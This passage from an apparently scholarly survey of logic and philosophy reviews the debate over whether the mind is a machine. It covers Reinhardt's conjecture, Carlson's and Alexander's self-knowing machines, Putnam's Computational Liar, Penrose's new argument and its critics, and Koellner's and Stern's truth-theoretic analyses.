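In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a machine can know that it is some machine. The difficulty lies in combining this knowledge with knowledge of factivity, since a machine that knows only factivity is fairly easy to build. Alexander describes one, simplifying earlier constructions by Carlson and Shapiro. He starts with a list of axioms that includes factivity and reads Kφ as "φ follows from the axioms and is true". Factivity then holds by definition. One checks that the other axioms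 hold too, so everything that follows from the axioms is true. The words "and is true" are therefore redundant, and the knower knows exactly what follows from the axioms, including factivity, all of which a machine can list.

The trick doesn't carry over directly when "some machine lists what I know" is one of the axioms. To check that axiom, one has to show that a machine can list the statements that follow from the axioms and are true. This becomes clear only after showing that "and are true" is redundant, which requires all the axioms to be true, including the one being checked.

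Carlson avoids the circle by dividing knowledge into stages, numbered by ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. Alexander (2015), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, explains the idea and uses a variant in which the axioms at each stage mention only what the knower knows at earlier stages, so one can prove them true stage by stage. Certain later stages add nothing that one could state at an earlier one, so one can drop the stage numbers at the end. Carlson's proof needs induction slightly beyond ε₀, the ordinal that Gentzen used to prove Peano arithmetic consistent. Alexander needs only a smaller ordinal, but his knower has no guarantee of introspection and knows only part of closure.

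Alexander's main theorem also suggests why "I am some machine" is so much safer than "I am machine e". Teaching a machine that everything it knows is true lets it prove more than before, so it then has a new program. Its belief that it is some machine remains true, but a belief about which machine it is may have become false. Lucas said in 1961 that a machine could take its own performance into account only by becoming a different machine. That is a good objection to a machine's claim to know its code, but not to its claim to be some machine.

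### Knowing one's code but not one's truthfulness

A machine can know its code if it gives up known factivity. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs one using the recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which also explains how a program can print its own text. For each number n, write down a theory containing arithmetic, closure, introspection and the statement "machine n lists what I know", but not factivity. From n one can compute the code of a machine that lists everything that follows from this theory. Kleene's theorem guarantees that for some n, machine n itself lists exactly this. For that n, the theory's statement about the knower's code is true. So are its other axioms, and everything that follows from them. The machine therefore knows only truths, and it knows which machine it is. (The codes in the construction also keep track of numbers substituted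 for variables, but this does not affect the idea.)

As Reinhardt's theorem requires, this machine does not know that everything it knows is true. It also doesn't know that it is consistent, because it has introspection and knows that it does. One might object that a machine that doesn't know its own truthfulness has only beliefs. Alexander replies that calling it a "believing machine" would suggest that it might assert falsehoods, although we can prove that it doesn't.

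Gödel had seen the same choice. According to Hao Wang's record of their conversations, which Koellner quotes, he said that if some computer is equivalent to mathematical intuition, then either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. Carlson's machine does not know its own exact specification, while Alexander's does not know that it works correctly.

The restriction applies only to self-knowledge. A machine can know both another machine's code and that the other machine's theorems are true. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) constructs families of theories in which each theory correctly states the code of every theory in the family and says that all those below it in a certain ordering are true. The ordering must have no infinite descending chains, at least if the theories include some elementary facts about ordinals. A machine that lists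 the consequences of a higher theory can therefore prove the Gödel sentence of a lower one, which is what Lucas says a mind can do to a machine.

### Lucas's claim and Carlson's machine

Epistemic arithmetic proves that the knower is consistent and that it knows this. As before, ¬K(0=1) follows from one instance of factivity. Here the knower knows that instance, so K¬K(0=1) follows by closure.

Carlson's machine therefore knows that it is consistent. It also has introspection, knows that it does, and knows that it is a machine. This refutes Lucas's claim that no consistent machine can assert its own consistency, if "its own consistency" means the consistency of what it knows.

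The claim is right if the machine has to assert the consistency of machine e, where e is a program that derives the machine's knowledge from its axioms in the usual way. Gödel's second theorem rules out that assertion. The way the program is written matters, because one can always modify e so that it never prints 0=1, and this property of the modified machine is easy to prove in arithmetic. If e is consistent, the modified machine prints the same sentences as e. But Carlson's machine could not know that the modified machine lists exactly what Carlson's machine knows, since this would again be knowledge of its own code.

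Lucas might object that the machine only prints a string and does not assert anything about itself. In Carlson's construction, however, Kφ is true exactly when the machine can derive φ, so the string expresses a truth about the machine. If Lucas also requires understanding, his case no longer depends on Gödel. Benacerraf makes this point about an imaginary machine called Maud, arguing that if she can't convince herself of anything because she is a machine, we hardly need Gödel's theorems to show that she is different from us.

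Carlson's machine knows that it is consistent, but it does not know the arithmetical sentence about e that Lucas's argument needs. A mind that knows its own consistency in the same way therefore does not help Lucas either.

### Koellner's verdict on the early arguments

Koellner uses these results to assess what he calls the first generation of arguments against Mechanism, those made by Lucas and by the physicist Roger Penrose in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. He works in a system called EAT, which adds a truth predicate to epistemic arithmetic. The predicate applies only to sentences that do not contain it, so it does not produce the Liar paradox. With this predicate, he can state in one sentence that some machine lists exactly the arithmetical sentences the mind knows.

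EAT proves Gödel's disjunction, which says that either no machine lists exactly what the mind knows or some arithmetical questions are absolutely undecidable. If a machine does list exactly what the mind knows, it lists only truths, so by the first incompleteness theorem it misses some truth of arithmetic. The mind can't know that truth, and it can't know the negation because the negation is false, so the question is absolutely undecidable.

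But EAT does not prove that no machine matches the mind, since Reinhardt showed that the weak claim is consistent with EAT. By Carlson's theorem, even the strong claim is consistent with it. Koellner grants the opponents of Mechanism a mind that knows every logical truth, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. An argument that fails for such a mind also fails for a weaker one that satisfies fewer of these principles.

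Lucas could add a further premise, for example that an idealized mind can determine whether any given system is consistent. Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, still an open problem when he wrote in 2018, to show how much this would assume. Peano arithmetic with the hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so determining whether that system is consistent would settle the hypothesis. A mind that could do this for every system would already have a power that no machine has, as would a mechanist who could always vouch correctly.

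Koellner says only that EAT "would seem" to cover the assumptions of Lucas and Penrose, because Lucas and Penrose do not state all their assumptions. His result does not make Mechanism any more likely. It also depends on the restrictions that keep K and the truth predicate from producing paradoxes, so it does not apply to arguments that need an unrestricted notion of truth, such as Penrose's later one.

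### Putnam's Computational Liar

In 1960 Putnam criticized the use of Gödel's theorem against Mechanism, but in *Reflexive reflections* (1985) he used the Kaplan–Montague paradox to argue against functionalism, the view that human minds are computing machines of some kind. Buechner's *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (2020) sets out the argument in detail.

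Let P be a program that describes how people ought to reason when they prove theorems or draw conclusions from evidence. The diagonal lemma gives an arithmetical sentence CL, the Computational Liar, that is true exactly when P accepts CL on no evidence.

1. If P accepts CL on some evidence, then CL is false, and P has endorsed a mathematical falsehood.
2. So one is justified in accepting P as a correct description of good reasoning only if one is justified in believing that P never accepts CL.
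3. That belief is equivalent to CL, so one is justified in believing CL.
4. P is supposed to cover all justified belief, so P accepts CL. By step 1, CL is false.

Putnam concludes that nobody could be justified in believing that P is a complete and correct description of our reasoning, even if it is one.

As in Reinhardt's theorem, the problem arises from knowing both the program and its correctness. But Putnam's argument covers every kind of justified belief, including belief based on observation. If it works, it threatens Gödel's suggestion that a mind might know with empirical certainty that the machine it is equivalent to produces only truths. Even then, minds could still be machines, and Buechner notes that Putnam does not claim that people can do something no machine can. A functionalist could accept the conclusion and say that some program describes us, though we could never be justified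 in saying which one.

Buechner first objects that it is unclear whether arithmetic can express "evidence", "acceptance" and "justified". Kaplan and Montague had explicit principles for knowledge, but Putnam gives none for justification. This objection seems less serious than Buechner suggests, because P is a program, and arithmetic can express whether a program ever accepts a given sentence. Step 2 is the weaker point. Justified beliefs can be false, so a good method of reasoning from evidence may sometimes endorse a falsehood, and one could be justified in accepting P while expecting it to make some mistakes. Putnam would have to explain why the particular mistake of accepting CL disqualifies P. Perhaps it does, since anyone can see in advance that it would be a mistake.

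Buechner also presents Putnam with a dilemma, based on a 1972 suggestion by the logician Georg Kreisel. Gödel's theorems concern proofs in formal systems, and Kreisel suggested that one might establish a system's soundness by other means, such as inductive evidence or philosophical reflection. If some of these methods escape Gödel's theorems, people could use them to justify P, and so could machines. But Putnam's P already contains every method that people are justified in using, so it is hard to see how a method that a machine can follow would escape the argument.

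Buechner argues that if no method escapes, we cannot prove any method of reasoning consistent, including the one Putnam uses. Every method might then be inconsistent, and no conclusion would be justified, which is absurd. But one can be justified in using a method without having proved it consistent. Mathematicians, for example, had good reason to trust arithmetic long before Gentzen proved it consistent.

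## Shapiro's criticism and Penrose's new argument, 1994–2018

In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose published a new argument that Koellner's verdict on the early arguments did not cover. It drops the premise that Lucas could not supply, that someone can inspect a machine's program and see that the machine is consistent. Penrose instead supposes that he is the machine and tries to derive its consistency from that. He spread the argument over several sections, and most of the first reviewers missed it, so Penrose (1996) restated it in one paragraph in his reply.

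### The argument line by line

Let F be a formal system that includes arithmetic. "I am F" means that F proves exactly what an idealized human mathematician can prove. With K as a knowledge predicate, this is ∀x(Fx ↔ Kx). Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. In the 2018 book chapter *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. Suppose I am F. Whatever I can prove is true, so whatever F proves is true.
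2. Whatever F′ proves is also true. If F′ proves φ, then F proves "if I am F, then φ". By line 1 this conditional is true, and I have supposed that I am F, so φ is true.
3. F′ is therefore consistent. So its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. Since F′ does not prove G(F′), F does not prove the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)".
5. But lines 1 to 3 are a proof of that conditional, so I know it.
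6. Since I am F, F proves it too, which contradicts line 4.

I am therefore not F. The same reasoning applies to any formal system, so none proves exactly what I can prove.

Line 1 uses factivity, and line 5 uses necessitation. Montague proved, without mentioning machines, that these two principles contradict each other for any knowledge predicate. A theory that contains both is therefore inconsistent and proves every statement, including that no machine matches the mind and that the mind matches a machine that prints "0=0" forever.

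Treating knowledge as an operator would avoid the contradiction, but then no single sentence could express "I am F", so there would be no axiom to add to F.

One might also try to do without necessitation by arguing that if I am F, then my proofs are F's proofs, so F must prove whatever I have just proved. Stern replies that this assumes I can recognize F as the system I am reasoning in. The argument would then show only that I cannot both be F and know that I am, which is close to what Reinhardt had already proved.

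### Chalmers and McCullough on trusting oneself

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, was the only reviewer to discuss the new argument in detail. He thought it free of the obvious flaws in Lucas's argument and in Penrose's earlier ones. In Chalmers's version, the mathematician knows that he is F, which gives a weaker conclusion than Penrose wanted. But Chalmers pointed out that even this conclusion would threaten artificial intelligence, because it would mean we could never discover that we were a particular system, even by studying the brain.

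Chalmers then argued that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption. Following a suggestion by the logician Daryl McCullough, he showed that a reasoner who is certain of its own consistency falls into contradiction. His argument uses essentially the same assumptions and steps as the consistency version of the Knower. It does not require the reasoner to be computable, so denying that the mind is a machine does not remove the contradiction. Chalmers concluded, "Perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know unassailably that we are sound."

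That conclusion is a little too strong. The derivation shows that one of the assumptions must be given up, and Chalmers admits that it could be a different one. As the theory S shows, it could be the assumption that the reasoner knows it has introspection. But Penrose cannot avoid the contradiction this way, because his second line of argument depends on the truth of sentences about the knower. He therefore needs factivity and not only consistency, and Montague's proof from factivity does not use introspection.

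McCullough (1995) gives an example without formulas in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*. A scientist connects a subject's brain to probes that read his beliefs. One light flashes when he believes the answer to a question is yes, and another when he believes it is no. The scientist asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the subject believes it won't, it flashes, and he is wrong. So if he is never wrong, the light stays dark and the correct answer is no, but he can't believe this without making it false. If he is certain that he is never wrong, and reasons from that, he therefore makes a mistake. Thinking harder would not help him, and the argument holds whether or not his brain is computable.

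McCullough adds that Penrose's reasoning, if it worked, would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including the non-computable physics that Penrose hoped would explain it. This is because one can construct a Gödel sentence from any mathematical description of which sentences a person finds certain, whether or not a computer could follow that description.

### Penrose's restriction to simple sentences

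Penrose replied that a reasoner can trust itself if it may assert only certain sentences. He limits it to what he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular Turing machine never halts. A system's Gödel sentence is a P-sentence because it is equivalent to the statement that a search for a certain proof never succeeds.

Penrose imagines a being that correctly announces which P-sentences are true, which no computer could do. The being can privately reflect that all its announcements are true without contradiction. The sentence one would use to derive a contradiction is about the being's own announcements and is not a P-sentence, so the being never has to announce whether it is true. Penrose compares this with set theory, where one can reason about sets and sets of sets but not about the set of all sets.

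The example shows that limited self-trust can be consistent, but it does not save the new argument. Suppose F′ proves a P-sentence φ. Then F proves "if I am F, then φ". This conditional mentions the mathematician's knowledge, so it is not a P-sentence, and trusting F about P-sentences gives no reason to think the conditional is true. Line 2 therefore fails. Line 6 also fails, because F has to match the mathematician only on P-sentences and so need not prove the conditional from line 5. Stern makes the same objection to restricting the principles to sentences of arithmetic.

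### Shapiro's two criticisms

By the late 1990s most logicians agreed that Penrose had not refuted Mechanism. The logician Per Lindström observed in 2006, in the second of two papers on the new argument, that they agreed less about why he had failed. Stewart Shapiro, one of the developers of epistemic arithmetic, made two quite different criticisms.

Shapiro's earlier criticism concerns what anti-mechanists are trying to refute. In *Incompleteness, Mechanism, and Optimism*, Shapiro (1998) imagines a mechanist who says that a machine M outputs all and only the arithmetical truths that a human being, or all human mathematicians together, "will ever or can ever know". He argues that the way the debate idealizes the knower leaves no mechanist thesis both plausible and precise enough for Gödel's theorems to refute.

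The difficulty lies in the two verbs in his formulation, "will" and "can". If Mechanism is about what human beings *will* know, it is trivially true, because they will only ever prove finitely many theorems and a machine can print any finite list. If it is about what they *can* know, we have to imagine a mathematician who never dies, forgets or makes mistakes, and decide what else this mathematician can do. McCullough's review contains a good test case, in which a mathematician starts with Peano arithmetic and keeps adding Gödel sentences. He notices that the process could be automated, collects all the resulting theories into one "Omega theory", and adds its Gödel sentence. He can go on to a second Omega theory, and eventually to an Omega-squared theory that combines all the Omega theories.

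How far the idealized mathematician gets depends on how we idealize him. If he follows a fixed rule for continuing, a machine can do the same. If he can always recognize the next step as sound, however complicated it becomes, we may already have given him a power that no machine has. The behaviour of actual mathematicians does not seem to settle which idealization is right. Penrose says that his "I" is an idealized human mathematician, so his argument faces this difficulty too.

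Shapiro's criticism is compatible with the belief that people are Turing machines, but it counts against Mechanism as a precise thesis. If there is no definite set of sentences that an idealized mind can prove, there is no set for a machine's output to match. Koellner and Stern grant the idealization for the sake of argument and ask whether the conclusion follows.

In 2003 Shapiro granted it too and examined the logic of the new argument. He found that the argument seems to need truth and knowability predicates that apply without restriction, even to sentences that contain them. With such predicates, its premises are inconsistent. Restricting the predicates in the usual ways either makes Penrose's steps invalid or requires assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Dividing knowability into levels, for example, brings the problem back at each level.

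This is close to the Knower, but Shapiro did not get it from Kaplan and Montague. The reference lists of his 1998 and 2003 papers include neither them nor Reinhardt, and the 2003 abstract puts unrestricted truth first and adds knowability in brackets. Stern does name Montague's theorem, along with an earlier result by Myhill, as the reason Penrose's premises conflict, and he credits Chalmers and Shapiro with noticing the inconsistency before him.

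### Gödel's remark and theories of truth

According to Hao Wang, Gödel said that if someone could clear up the "intensional paradoxes", then "one would get a clear proof that mind is not [a] machine". These paradoxes involve notions such as proof, knowledge and belief, and include the Knower.

Koellner and Stern independently found a way to test the remark. They treat truth as the source of the trouble and state the principles of knowledge with an explicit truth predicate T:

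- Whatever is known is true: ∀x(Kx → Tx).
- If the theory proves T(⌜φ⌝), then it proves K(⌜φ⌝).

If φ and T(⌜φ⌝) were always interchangeable, the two principles would be equivalent to factivity and necessitation. The Liar shows that φ and T(⌜φ⌝) can't always be interchangeable, so one chooses a consistent theory of truth and adds the two principles to it. The result is also consistent, because one can read "known" as "true" throughout.

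Penrose's argument still fails in such a theory. Line 2 now has to show that everything F′ proves is true. For this, the step from φ to T(⌜φ⌝) must be allowed when φ is "I am F", and the truths must be closed under modus ponens, the step from A and "if A then B" to B. Line 3 also requires that no false sentence of arithmetic be true in the sense of T.

If these assumptions hold for all sentences, they are inconsistent even without any assumptions about knowledge. Take a Liar sentence λ, with λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝). If λ held, it would be true by the first assumption, but by the definition of λ it would also not be true. So ¬λ holds, and by the first assumption ¬λ is true. But ¬λ and the definition of λ imply that λ is true as well. Since the truths are closed under modus ponens, 0=1 is also true, contradicting the last assumption.

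Stern shows that limiting the first assumption and the principles of knowledge to sentences that do not contain T still leads to a contradiction, this time through the sentence δ from Montague's proof. Giving up closure under modus ponens instead removes the contradiction, but the conclusion no longer follows. Stern shows this by constructing models of the remaining principles in which a machine lists everything that is known.

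### Koellner's system DTK

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, uses a theory of truth that the logician Solomon Feferman published in 2008. The theory has an extra predicate for sentences that are determinate, that is, either true or false. Koellner adds knowledge and calls the result DTK. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain how it works. In DTK, φ and T(⌜φ⌝) are equivalent if φ is determinate. One may conclude that φ is known only after proving both φ and that φ is determinate. All sentences of arithmetic are determinate, but Liar sentences are not.

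Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. The sentence "I am F" is about all sentences, including indeterminate ones, and is itself indeterminate. Koellner objects that Penrose introduces truth at one step and knowledge at another for indeterminate sentences like this one.

Koellner also proves that DTK contains no better argument. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but if it is correct about arithmetic, it can neither prove nor refute that some machine matches the mind's arithmetical knowledge. It also can't settle whether there are absolutely undecidable sentences. Both results still hold under stronger principles for knowledge. So at least one reasonable treatment of the paradoxes does not give the proof that Gödel expected. Koellner thinks that other plausible theories of truth will do no better, though nobody can survey all of them.

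Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend part of Penrose's argument by reading "I am F" as a claim about arithmetical sentences only. The claim is then determinate, and they argue that this makes the two disputed steps legitimate. They conclude that if F matches the mind on arithmetic, the mind knows some determinate sentence outside arithmetic that F does not prove. They do not conclude that the mind knows more arithmetic than any machine.

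Even if this is right, it does not refute Mechanism as a thesis about arithmetic. It also contrasts oddly with epistemic arithmetic, where Carlson's machine lists everything the knower knows, including sentences about his own knowledge. Presumably, epistemic arithmetic could not express the extra sentence, which might be a claim about everything F proves and everything the mind knows.

In their 2024 note, Corradini and Galvan add that if F proves an arithmetical sentence that the mind cannot know, then the mind cannot know that F is consistent. This is mistaken, because their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only arithmetical truths. An example Lucas mentions, a consistent system plus the negation of its Gödel sentence, is a counterexample. If the original system is Peano arithmetic, anyone who accepts Gentzen's proof can know that the enlarged system is consistent, but nobody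 can know the falsehood it proves. The argument works if one replaces "consistent" with "sound".

### Stern's proof from the Liar

In *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, Stern (2018) shows that one can prove that the mind is not a machine in a different theory of truth. The theory is KF (Kripke–Feferman), which the philosopher Tim Maudlin defended in 2004 as the right solution to the paradoxes of truth. The proof needs three principles: whatever is known is true; if T(⌜φ⌝), then φ; and a disjunction is true only if one of its parts is true.

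He also assumes that every formal system under consideration proves all the truths of classical logic, which he calls "Orthodoxy about Logic". With λ as before, the proof goes like this.

1. Suppose that some formal system proves exactly what the mind knows.
2. Whatever is known is true, so everything the system proves is true.
3. "λ or not λ" is a truth of classical logic. The system proves it, whatever its axioms are, so it is true.
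4. Therefore λ is true or ¬λ is true.
5. If λ is true, then ¬λ, because λ is equivalent to its own untruth. If ¬λ is true, then again ¬λ. So ¬λ in either case.
6. By the definition of λ, ¬λ means that λ is true. So λ, which contradicts step 5.

The proof is valid, and its principles are consistent if KF is. It doesn't use Gödel's theorems or require the mind to know that it is consistent. But in the chapter on Penrose, Stern finds it unconvincing. Participants in the debate about Mechanism assume that what a good mathematical system proves is true. In KF, however, "λ or not λ" is provable but not true, so every classical system proves something untrue. The proof relies on this oddity, and Stern sees no intuitive idea behind it.

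The weakness also shows in how the mind and the machine differ in this proof. The machine asserts everything the mind knows, but it also asserts "λ or not λ", which the mind can't know because it isn't true. If we drop Orthodoxy about Logic, we can describe a knower who knows exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic, none of which contain the word "true". He satisfies Stern's three principles, and a machine can list what he knows. The proof also fails if we compare the mind and the machine only on arithmetic, because λ is not an arithmetical sentence.

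Stern leaves the question more open in the paper on KF. KF proves that the mind is not a machine but can't prove that this conclusion is *true*. Maudlin allows people to assert and believe some sentences that are not true, including the theorems of KF. On that view, one may assert that the mind is not a machine as long as one doesn't add that this is true.

Stern's doubts extend to every argument that starts from "suppose I am F" and keeps classical logic. The supposition implies that F's theorems are true, but I cannot tell from it which sentences are theorems. So I can use only what every such system proves, which is little more than the truths of logic. He concludes that a contradiction can follow only in a theory where some truth of logic is not true.
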